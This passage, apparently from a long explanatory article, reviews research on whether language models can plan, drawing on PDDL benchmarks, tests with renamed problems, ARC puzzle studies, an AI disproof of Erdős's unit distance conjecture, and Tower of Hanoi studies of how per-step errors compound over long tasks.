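| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out less than four months apart, going by the version dates in the study. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from 20 tasks to 205 probably came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

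Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem.

Scores vary widely between domains. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved by the best planner overall, by Gemini 3.1 Pro and by GPT-5. For the models, the number after the arrow is the score with random names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
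|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 |
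| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 |

The models were strongest in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner along the way can tighten only one nut, so it makes sense to pick up every spanner. LAMA, a general-purpose search program, has no such rule and may waste a lot of time on plans that leave one behind, which is presumably why it solved only 15 of these tasks. But in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up the sampling and photography, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as LAMA.

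### What happened when the names changed

Planners don't use the meanings of names, so random names don't change their results. Every model that had solved any tasks with the original names did worse overall with random ones. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about two fifths fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought for these tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

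Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on these obfuscated tasks and found that the model often identified the original domain, for example recognizing Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The model could therefore still use what it remembered about the four domains it recognized.

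However, its scores held up equally well in the domains it did not recognize. It solved four fewer tasks in Childsnack and one fewer in each of the other three, so its total for the unrecognized domains fell from 141 to 134. Its total for the recognized ones fell from 104 to 97. If recognizing a domain had kept the model's scores up, they should have fallen more in the unrecognized domains.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Transport after the renaming, and Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld score rose from 35 to 39. Random names are unlikely to make a problem easier, so both gains are probably due to chance.

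### Did Gemini beat the planners?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. The three planners also have different strengths. LAMA did better than Scorpion Maidu on Rovers, and DecStar did better than it on Spanner and Childsnack. Running all three on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini.

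Running all three planners would still take little computing power. Each had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task, and typically needed only seconds for the tasks it solved. The models ran on clusters of graphics processors, and DeepSeek R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of their memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, and call this difference decisive for practical use. The planners might also have solved more tasks with more time, although search problems often grow so fast that even ten times as much time helps only a little.

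The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better planner than the specialized programs, but strong evidence that it can plan without using one. A company with exact rules and a PDDL file has little reason to use a language model to search for the plan. People usually argue for language models because they can start from a plain request, but Corrêa and colleagues gave every model the problem in PDDL, so they didn't test this. A combined system may be the best choice, since using either Gemini or the best planner, whichever was stronger in each domain, would have solved at least 282 of the 360 tasks.

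### Can models find shortest plans?

Corrêa and colleagues accepted plans of any length. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed the routine of putting every block on the table first, which can take many more steps than necessary.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems for which they could calculate the shortest length. The model has to get certain blocks out of their towers and stack them on one another. In most of the problems each of these target blocks is in a separate tower, so a shortest plan removes the blocks on top of each target and then stacks the targets:

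Shortest length = 2 × (blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

If one target is under seven blocks and the other is under three, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 targets. LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25 targets, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems. Both planners had a time limit of only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

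Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini's successful plans are always as short as possible. This is hard to reconcile with their overall figures, in which the model solved about 58% of the problems with many targets but found a shortest plan for only 21%. When two targets shared a tower, the success rate was similar, but the model found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to have had a good routine for separate towers but could not adapt it well when the targets got in each other's way.

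A language model can also help with optimal planning by writing part of a planner. The search method A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost. The program that computes the estimate is called a heuristic.

In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic for each of 13 domains, together with a proof that it never overestimates the number of actions needed. The proof checker Lean verified every proof. For an elevator, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (getting on and getting off), one for each passenger already inside, and one for each floor, other than the current one, where the elevator still has to stop. With three people waiting, one inside and four other floors to visit,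 any plan needs at least 11 actions (2 × 3 + 1 + 4).

With these heuristics, the search program solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. In three new domains that had never been public, the search program solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. GPT-5.6 Sol had evidently analysed the domains well enough to improve on a general-purpose planner. But it wrote the heuristics only once per domain, and A* found the plans, so the experiment does not show that the model can find shortest plans by itself.

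### A harsher verdict from ACPBench Hard

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ACPBench Hard* that even the best models have "a very long way to go before they can reliably plan". A revised version appeared in 2026, so a reader could easily think the paper contradicts the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

Instead of asking for whole plans, Kokel and colleagues mostly asked about the separate judgments that a planning program makes. They wrote 1,040 questions of eight types, using 13 domains. Four of the types can be illustrated with the three blocks:

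- **Applicability:** list every legal action. At the start there are two, unstacking C from A and picking up B.
- **Next action:** name an action that brings the goal closer. Unstacking C does, but picking up B does not.
- **Reachability:** name a fact that can never become true, such as A being on top of itself.
- **Landmarks:** name a fact that must become true at some point in every plan, such as A being clear.

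The best model overall, o1-preview, scored 80% on choosing the next action and 89% on predicting an action's effects. It scored only 44% on listing the legal actions and 12% on naming an action that can never become legal.

The age of the models explains part of the difference. Kokel and colleagues tested o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, but not GPT-5 or any version of Gemini. Age can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek R1 was in both studies and solved 157 of the 360 planning tasks but scored only 5% on listing legal actions.

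Results also depend on the questions and the scoring. A model that names only one of the two legal actions for the three blocks gets no credit, but it may still be able to start a good plan. GPT-OSS-120B scored zero on listing legal actions but 78% on choosing the next action, which also has to be legal, so it must have had a good deal of information about which actions were possible. o1-preview correctly identified the first illegal step in a plan only 26% of the time, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one step.

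Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for a reasoning model to work through a problem. They allowed GPT-OSS 4,000 tokens and saw no obvious benefit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 60,000 on the planning tasks. Most of their prompts described the problems in English. Adding the PDDL files, which the models in the other study always had, raised DeepSeek V3's average score from 39% to 47%.

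Some of the weaknesses may be more lasting. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions on newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Larger model size and longer reasoning improved results on judging which actions are legal and what they change, but hardly improved results on reachability and landmarks. These models are much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the largest systems may not have the same weakness.

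A benchmark like this is useful to someone who wants a model to supply parts of a planning program, where a missing legal action could keep the program from finding the only solution. The tests with complete plans are more direct evidence of whether a model can produce a working plan.

### Newer results and impossible goals

The small problems in PlanBench are now too easy for some models. The experiment by La Malfa and colleagues showed that Gemini 3 Flash hardly needs a planner for them. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a harder Blocksworld set and all 48 in Grippers. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved 13 of the Blocksworld problems and 7 of the Grippers problems, with a limit of five minutes for each problem. The comparison favours the model because the researchers deliberately chose problems that are difficult for classical planners, but solving all 96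 is still impressive.

These tests all used problems that have a solution. A good planner should also notice when no plan can work, for example when the cheapest room in Chicago costs more than the couple's whole budget. A validator can't check that conclusion because there is no plan to execute, so the tester needs either a proof that the goal is impossible or a problem built to be impossible.

Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 impossible Blocksworld problems by adding one fact to the goal. For example, if the goal were "A is on B" and "B is on C", adding "C is on A" would require the blocks to sit on one another in a circle. OpenAI's o1-preview recognized 27% of the problems as impossible. For 54%, it wrote a full plan anyway.

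More recent tests found an even lower rate. For *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 problems in English, ten of them impossible, and kept a hidden PDDL version to check the answers. They tested four models with various prompts and agent designs. The systems recognized impossible problems less than 10% of the time, but almost never gave up on solvable ones. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old and small, so current flagship models may do better.

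In the same study, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote the whole plan first. When agents instead carried out actions one at a time, and a single illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%.

Acting step by step was harder for the agents, even though an agent could have asked for the full description, worked out a plan and carried it out within its limit on calls. The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most of the failed attempts ended with an illegal action. Adding a critic or a memory of earlier mistakes did not help. Even when a model writes valid plans, a tester therefore still has to test the agent built on it, and should include some trips that are impossible within the budget.

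## Telling a new plan from a remembered one

A validator can confirm that a plan works, but not whether the model devised it or adapted one from its training text. The difference matters most for unusual requests, where there may be nothing suitable to adapt. Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by changing the problems and comparing the scores.

### Kambhampati's hypothesis

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, is the best-known defender of the memory explanation. He set it out in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) repeats it with small revisions. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds text word by word from patterns in its training material, so it can blend several sources or garble the one it needs. Kambhampati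 calls this "universal approximate retrieval".

Kambhampati divides planning into two parts. The first is knowledge, such as which actions exist, what they require and how similar jobs usually go. The second is assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He thinks that models are good at the first part and that people often mistake it for the second. A model may contain a great deal of information about Chicago's trains, hotels and museums and still produce a plan in which the hotel uses up the money for dinner.

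His main evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems, and its success rate fell sharply when his group disguised the names in them. He compares the model to a job candidate who is asked "Why are manhole covers round?" A good answer used to be evidence of analytical skill, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

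By 2026, Kambhampati had extended the hypothesis to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that they are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks training on tasks with checkable answers shows a model many examples of correct steps, and the model then combines steps similar to those. Newer models can follow longer sequences of steps, but he thinks that most of the time they "probably are not learning the algorithm". He also doubts that the text a model writes before answering describes its reasoning.

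### Could any result refute it?

If a model adapts remembered plans, it should do better on problems that closely resemble those in its training data, including in their wording, and its mistakes should tend to resemble the answers to those familiar problems. If it works from the stated rules, its success should depend mainly on how many steps a problem needs and how those steps interfere with each other, and the names used in the problem should matter little.

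In practice the predictions overlap, because a system can plan imperfectly. Most people would also find a problem about trains and hotels easier than the same problem written in nonsense words.

Kambhampati argued that any improvement from training a model further on solved planning problems would only show that planning had been turned into retrieval from memory: "It doesn't prove that LLMs are able to plan." That is reasonable if the test problems closely resemble the practice problems. As a general rule, though, it would make the hypothesis impossible to refute, since all of a model's abilities come from training. Chess players also learn by practice, and they can still work out what to do in a new position.

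The retrieval hypothesis has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, models reproduce or lightly adapt solutions they have seen, so they should fail on new problems with meaningless names. Kambhampati treated GPT-4's failure on such problems as evidence for the hypothesis, so success on them should count against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a set of newly generated tasks, and solved only 6% fewer when the names were replaced with random ones, which makes the narrow version very hard to defend for that model.

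In the broad version, models recall methods and combine them. This predicts failure only on problems that no combination of known methods can solve, and we rarely know in advance which problems those are. Without a list of them, the broad version can describe almost any success after the fact. Kambhampati's remark about algorithms is easier to test, because a model that has learned a rule should apply it correctly across many cases.

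### New problems

If a problem is written after a model's training has ended, the model can't solve it by recalling the answer, but it could still solve it by recalling a routine. In Blocksworld, for example, the routine of putting every block on the table first works however new the problem is.

A lower score on new problems is also ambiguous, because contamination may have inflated the old score or the new problems may be harder. Both explanations could apply to a comparison that uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. These aren't planning problems, but they raise the same issue of whether a model works from a general rule or from something more superficial.

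ConceptARC is a simpler set of such puzzles, organized around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and has been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same concepts (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026). They published 1,600 of these puzzles in November 2026 as ConceptARC-100. Eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones.

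Mondorf and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination, but the puzzles also differ in other ways. In the original set, for example, the solver usually shows a count as a separate bar, while in the new set the bars or stripes lie on top of the input grid. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets. The 23-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much the models had memorized.

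### New names for old problems

Renaming avoids this difficulty because the underlying problem stays the same. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless strings. The legal moves and the shortest plans did not change.

| Names replaced | Valid plans (out of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% |
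| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| All | 16 | 40.0% |

The experiment tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model from 2024. The fall from 67.5% to 40.0% is a difference of 11 plans out of 40. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap slightly, running from 52% to 80% with no names replaced and from 26% to 55% with all of them replaced. The evidence for a real drop is somewhat better than the overlap suggests, because the model attempted the same 40 problems each time.

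In a separate run by Debnath and colleagues, the same model solved only 30% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 35% of a different set with disguised names. Its score with ordinary names differed between this run and the renaming experiment by more than the 27.5 points it dropped when names were disguised in that experiment. This is probably because the renaming experiment used only problems that a simple search program had solved, so they were easier. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about the strongest commercial models, and the 27.5-point drop shouldn't be applied to them.

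The model never declined to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed or illegal actions. The checker also rejected any plan that used an old name where the new one was required, so a model could have found the right move and still failed by writing the familiar "pick-up".

The drop shows that this model's success depended on familiar words. That is equally consistent with the model adapting remembered plans and with it applying the rules but making mistakes when "holding" becomes a random string.

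A newer model also depends on familiar notation. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of GPT-5.2 on ARC puzzles. Models normally receive the puzzle grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another.

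Beger and colleagues conclude that training on such puzzles had made the model rely too much on the digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. GPT-5.2 still solved nearly two thirds of the puzzles in an unusual notation, so memory of the usual notation can explain only part of its score.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Conversely, a tester can keep a problem's familiar appearance but change a detail that matters. An interviewer could tell the candidate that the local manhole covers are square and ask what might go wrong. Someone reciting a memorized answer would explain why round covers are a good idea.

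The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash works this way, since walking is sensible for most errands at that distance. So do the impossible Blocksworld problems, for which o1-preview often wrote a plan anyway. A wrong answer that would have been right for the familiar problem is better evidence of recall than an ordinary mistake. But it doesn't show that the model can't handle the change, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered the car-wash question correctly when a prompt made it state the task first.

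Small alterations to ARC puzzles can test this more systematically. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) showed models pairs of grids and asked whether each pair followed the puzzle's rule. Some pairs contained an error, which changed the right answer from yes to no. Errors that people had made or designed were the hardest to catch, since they often came close to the real rule. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 8% of these errors on public puzzles and 47% on 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote. The other four models accepted between 60% and 71% on the new puzzles.

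This may be because the models knew the public puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6 is known to have trained on them. But the human errors for the new puzzles were also probably subtler, because the researchers had designed some of them for the purpose, while the public collection includes many obviously wrong attempts. A few examples can also fit more than one rule, so some of the "errors" may follow a different rule that fits.

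### Asking for the rule

A model can reach a correct answer through the wrong rule. In their main experiment, Beger and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute therefore asked three models from 2025 to produce the final grid for each ConceptARC puzzle and state their rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the intended concept.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong final grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second-lowest digit among the least common colours, which happened to give the right answer.

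The table covers 480 test grids. The models received them as digits, could run Python code and had a medium reasoning budget. A shortcut is a rule that fits the examples without using the intended concept. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Shortcut | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
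| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a shortcut or a wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of the people's rules. Leaving those out raises it to about 9%. If all of them were shortcuts or wrong, it would be 26%, close to o3's figure, though that seems unlikely.

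People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits that made some of the shortcuts possible. Nobody knows how often people would use such shortcuts if they saw digits too.

The stated rules seem to be fairly good evidence of what the models did. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the final grid matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was right. But when the researchers ran 48 of the grids three times, each model's rule received the same classification in all three runs only a little over half the time.

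Gemini's strange sorting rule is a shortcut that depends on coincidences in one puzzle's examples, so Gemini probably found it by examining those examples rather than by remembering an answer. The study is good evidence that correct answers can make a model seem to grasp a general concept better than it does, but much weaker evidence for approximate retrieval.

Counting correct answers can also understate how often a model finds the rule. When given pictures instead of digits, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the right grid 29% of the time, because it often found the rule and then failed to apply it.

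### Using one rule in several ways

In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested whether newer models could use a rule in other ways. The models had to judge pairs of grids, write a program for the rule, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a final grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each produced the correct final grid for 84% to 89% of 400 public ARC puzzles. But Gemini passed all five extra tasks on only 58% of those puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On the 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

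Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort. The new puzzles appear to be harder than the public ones. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, so an ordinary person might not do well on the new puzzles either.

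The researchers also report that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A low rate is expected, because a correct program should almost never agree with a wrong answer. Each task also took place in a separate session, so the model couldn't refer to the program it had written. The results do show that a model can write down the right rule in one session and break it in another.

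GPT-5.4's programs were much more reliable than its direct answers. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tasks and gave it ten new variants of each. It failed at least one variant for 15 of the puzzles. The programs it had already written passed when tested on up to 10,000 further examples. A company that needs a rule applied the same way every time would do better to have the model write a program and run the program.

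### Ten grids for each rule

ConceptARC-100 measures consistency more directly, because every puzzle has ten test grids that follow the same rule. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, and no other model solved all ten more often.

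This counts against the idea that the model usually finds the exact rule and applies it perfectly, since it would then get all ten grids right or none. But the model may have known the rule even when it missed a grid. A model that knew every rule but had a 10% chance of a copying error on each grid would complete all ten for only 35% of the puzzles.

Part of the problem may be that each puzzle showed only three examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles, and it solved all ten grids for only 2% of them. With 24 examples per puzzle, the same kind of network solved all ten grids for 58%. These networks aren't language models, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that three examples often leave a learner with a partial rule.

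Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations after it had read the examples. In the middle layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to have similar representations even when they looked different. The model therefore had information about the type of change, not just the appearance of the grids. They did not test whether the model used that information to produce its answers.

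### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because a model can't be recalling a proof if nobody has proved the result before. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled this well-known problem in May 2026.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine dots to illustrate the problem. In a line, they form eight pairs one inch apart, while a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a carefully spaced grid gives slightly more pairs as the number of points, n, grows. He conjectured that, for any positive ε, no arrangement could have more than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. The model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The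 mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model without any scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, writes that no person intervened once the model had the problem. His comments appear in a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

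The methods were mostly known already. Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems and used established theorems to show that suitable ones exist. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told Scientific American that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

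Knowing the methods wasn't enough. Sawin explains in the companion paper that the natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one other number system and use larger and larger numbers from it. That gives exactly Erdős's result, so a mathematician who tried it would have had no reason to think changing the system could help. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated systems. It also had to look for a counterexample when most experts believed there was none.

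Gowers suggests measuring how much of a proof is new by finding the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Anything the expert already knows, or could look up, needs little or no hint. For this proof, the hints might include looking for a counterexample and trying a sequence of number systems. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and shorter than the set for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related conjecture. Nobody has calculated such a measure, but it improves on labelling a proof either "remembered" or "new".

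OpenAI had also tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this success doesn't show how often it can solve such problems. Outside experts saw only an edited version of its chain of thought, which limits what they could learn about how it found the idea.

Gowers was relieved that the result was a counterexample, because proving the conjecture would have been more likely to require a major new idea. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He also expected that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

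Kambhampati warned that a person who knows the answer can steer a model towards it without meaning to. He compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Such steering can't explain the unit distance result, because nobody knew the answer and, by Gowers's account, nobody intervened.

The result is strong evidence against the narrow version of Kambhampati's hypothesis, at least for the model that produced it. It doesn't refute the broad version, because the model may have retrieved known methods and recombined them, as human mathematicians also do. But if "retrieval" includes choosing the right methods, adapting them to a new problem and joining them into a long argument without a mistake, it covers nearly everything we would otherwise call reasoning.

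The result is much weaker evidence about an ordinary product, because it came from an internal model working on a precisely stated problem with a checkable answer. A trip assistant may run on a cheaper model that spends a few seconds on each request. A tester still has to change a single fare or departure time and check whether the assistant's itinerary changes as it should.

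## Testing longer tasks and practical plans

An assistant might need ten lookups and bookings to arrange a weekend in Chicago, and two hundred to arrange a three-week tour of Europe. If it manages the weekend but not the tour, the reason may be that the tour is harder to plan, because more cities and dates have to fit together. Or the assistant may make an occasional slip, and two hundred steps give it more chances to do so. To tell which explanation is right, a tester needs tasks that get longer without getting harder to plan.

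### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi is such a task. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. The player moves the nine in the same way, starting with the top eight, and so on down to a single disk.

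The same method solves the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Suppose a model knows the method, gets each move right with probability p regardless of what came before, and can't correct a mistake. Its chance of completing T moves is then p^T. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so with 99.9% accuracy per move, the model's chance of solving it is 0.999^1023, or about 36%, even though it knows the method.

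Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps, H, at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 | 1,050 |

Raising a system's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the system manage tasks about ten times as long.

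Sinha and colleagues showed that real errors are not independent, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a long list of common words, each with a number. At each turn, it is given one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

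Its accuracy on individual steps fell as well. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones, so a model's own errors make further errors more likely. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. They could also complete far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

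### Apple's puzzles

The best-known study of puzzle length is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles, each in increasing sizes. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The last column gives the approximate size at which accuracy fell to about zero.

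| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
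| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one in a set order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed completely on the largest ones.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the collapse point they began to write shorter ones, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what extra reasoning can achieve.

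Models that often completed about 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed a river crossing that takes 11, so length alone can't explain these results. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

A constant error rate doesn't explain the Hanoi results either. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 95% of those puzzles, it got about 99.8% of individual moves right, and at that rate it would solve 66% of puzzles with eight disks. It actually solved almost none, and its first wrong move typically came 40 to 50 moves in. The models evidently made errors at a higher rate on larger puzzles, even near the beginning.

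### Objections and replies

In the most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply began with the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token answer has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

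Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before 12 disks, and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But that doesn't explain why a model would make a wrong move within the first 50, as Shojaee and colleagues pointed out in a revised version of their paper. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. They therefore knew the method but had trouble carrying it out.

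This doesn't show that they could have worked the method out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and they may have recalled it. Shojaee and colleagues object to programs for a similar reason, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam.

They also report that giving models the algorithm in the prompt did not help, which they consider especially damaging because following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. But if the models already knew the Hanoi method, reminding them of it would make little difference. And the algorithm supplied for checker jumping is a search that tries moves and backs up when they fail, so following it step by step could take far longer than writing out the solution.

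Some of the original river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Apple's team had scored these as failures. The team removed the impossible puzzles from the revised version and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

**Random sampling.** Because models pick tokens partly at random, a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky picks were not the main cause. Errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

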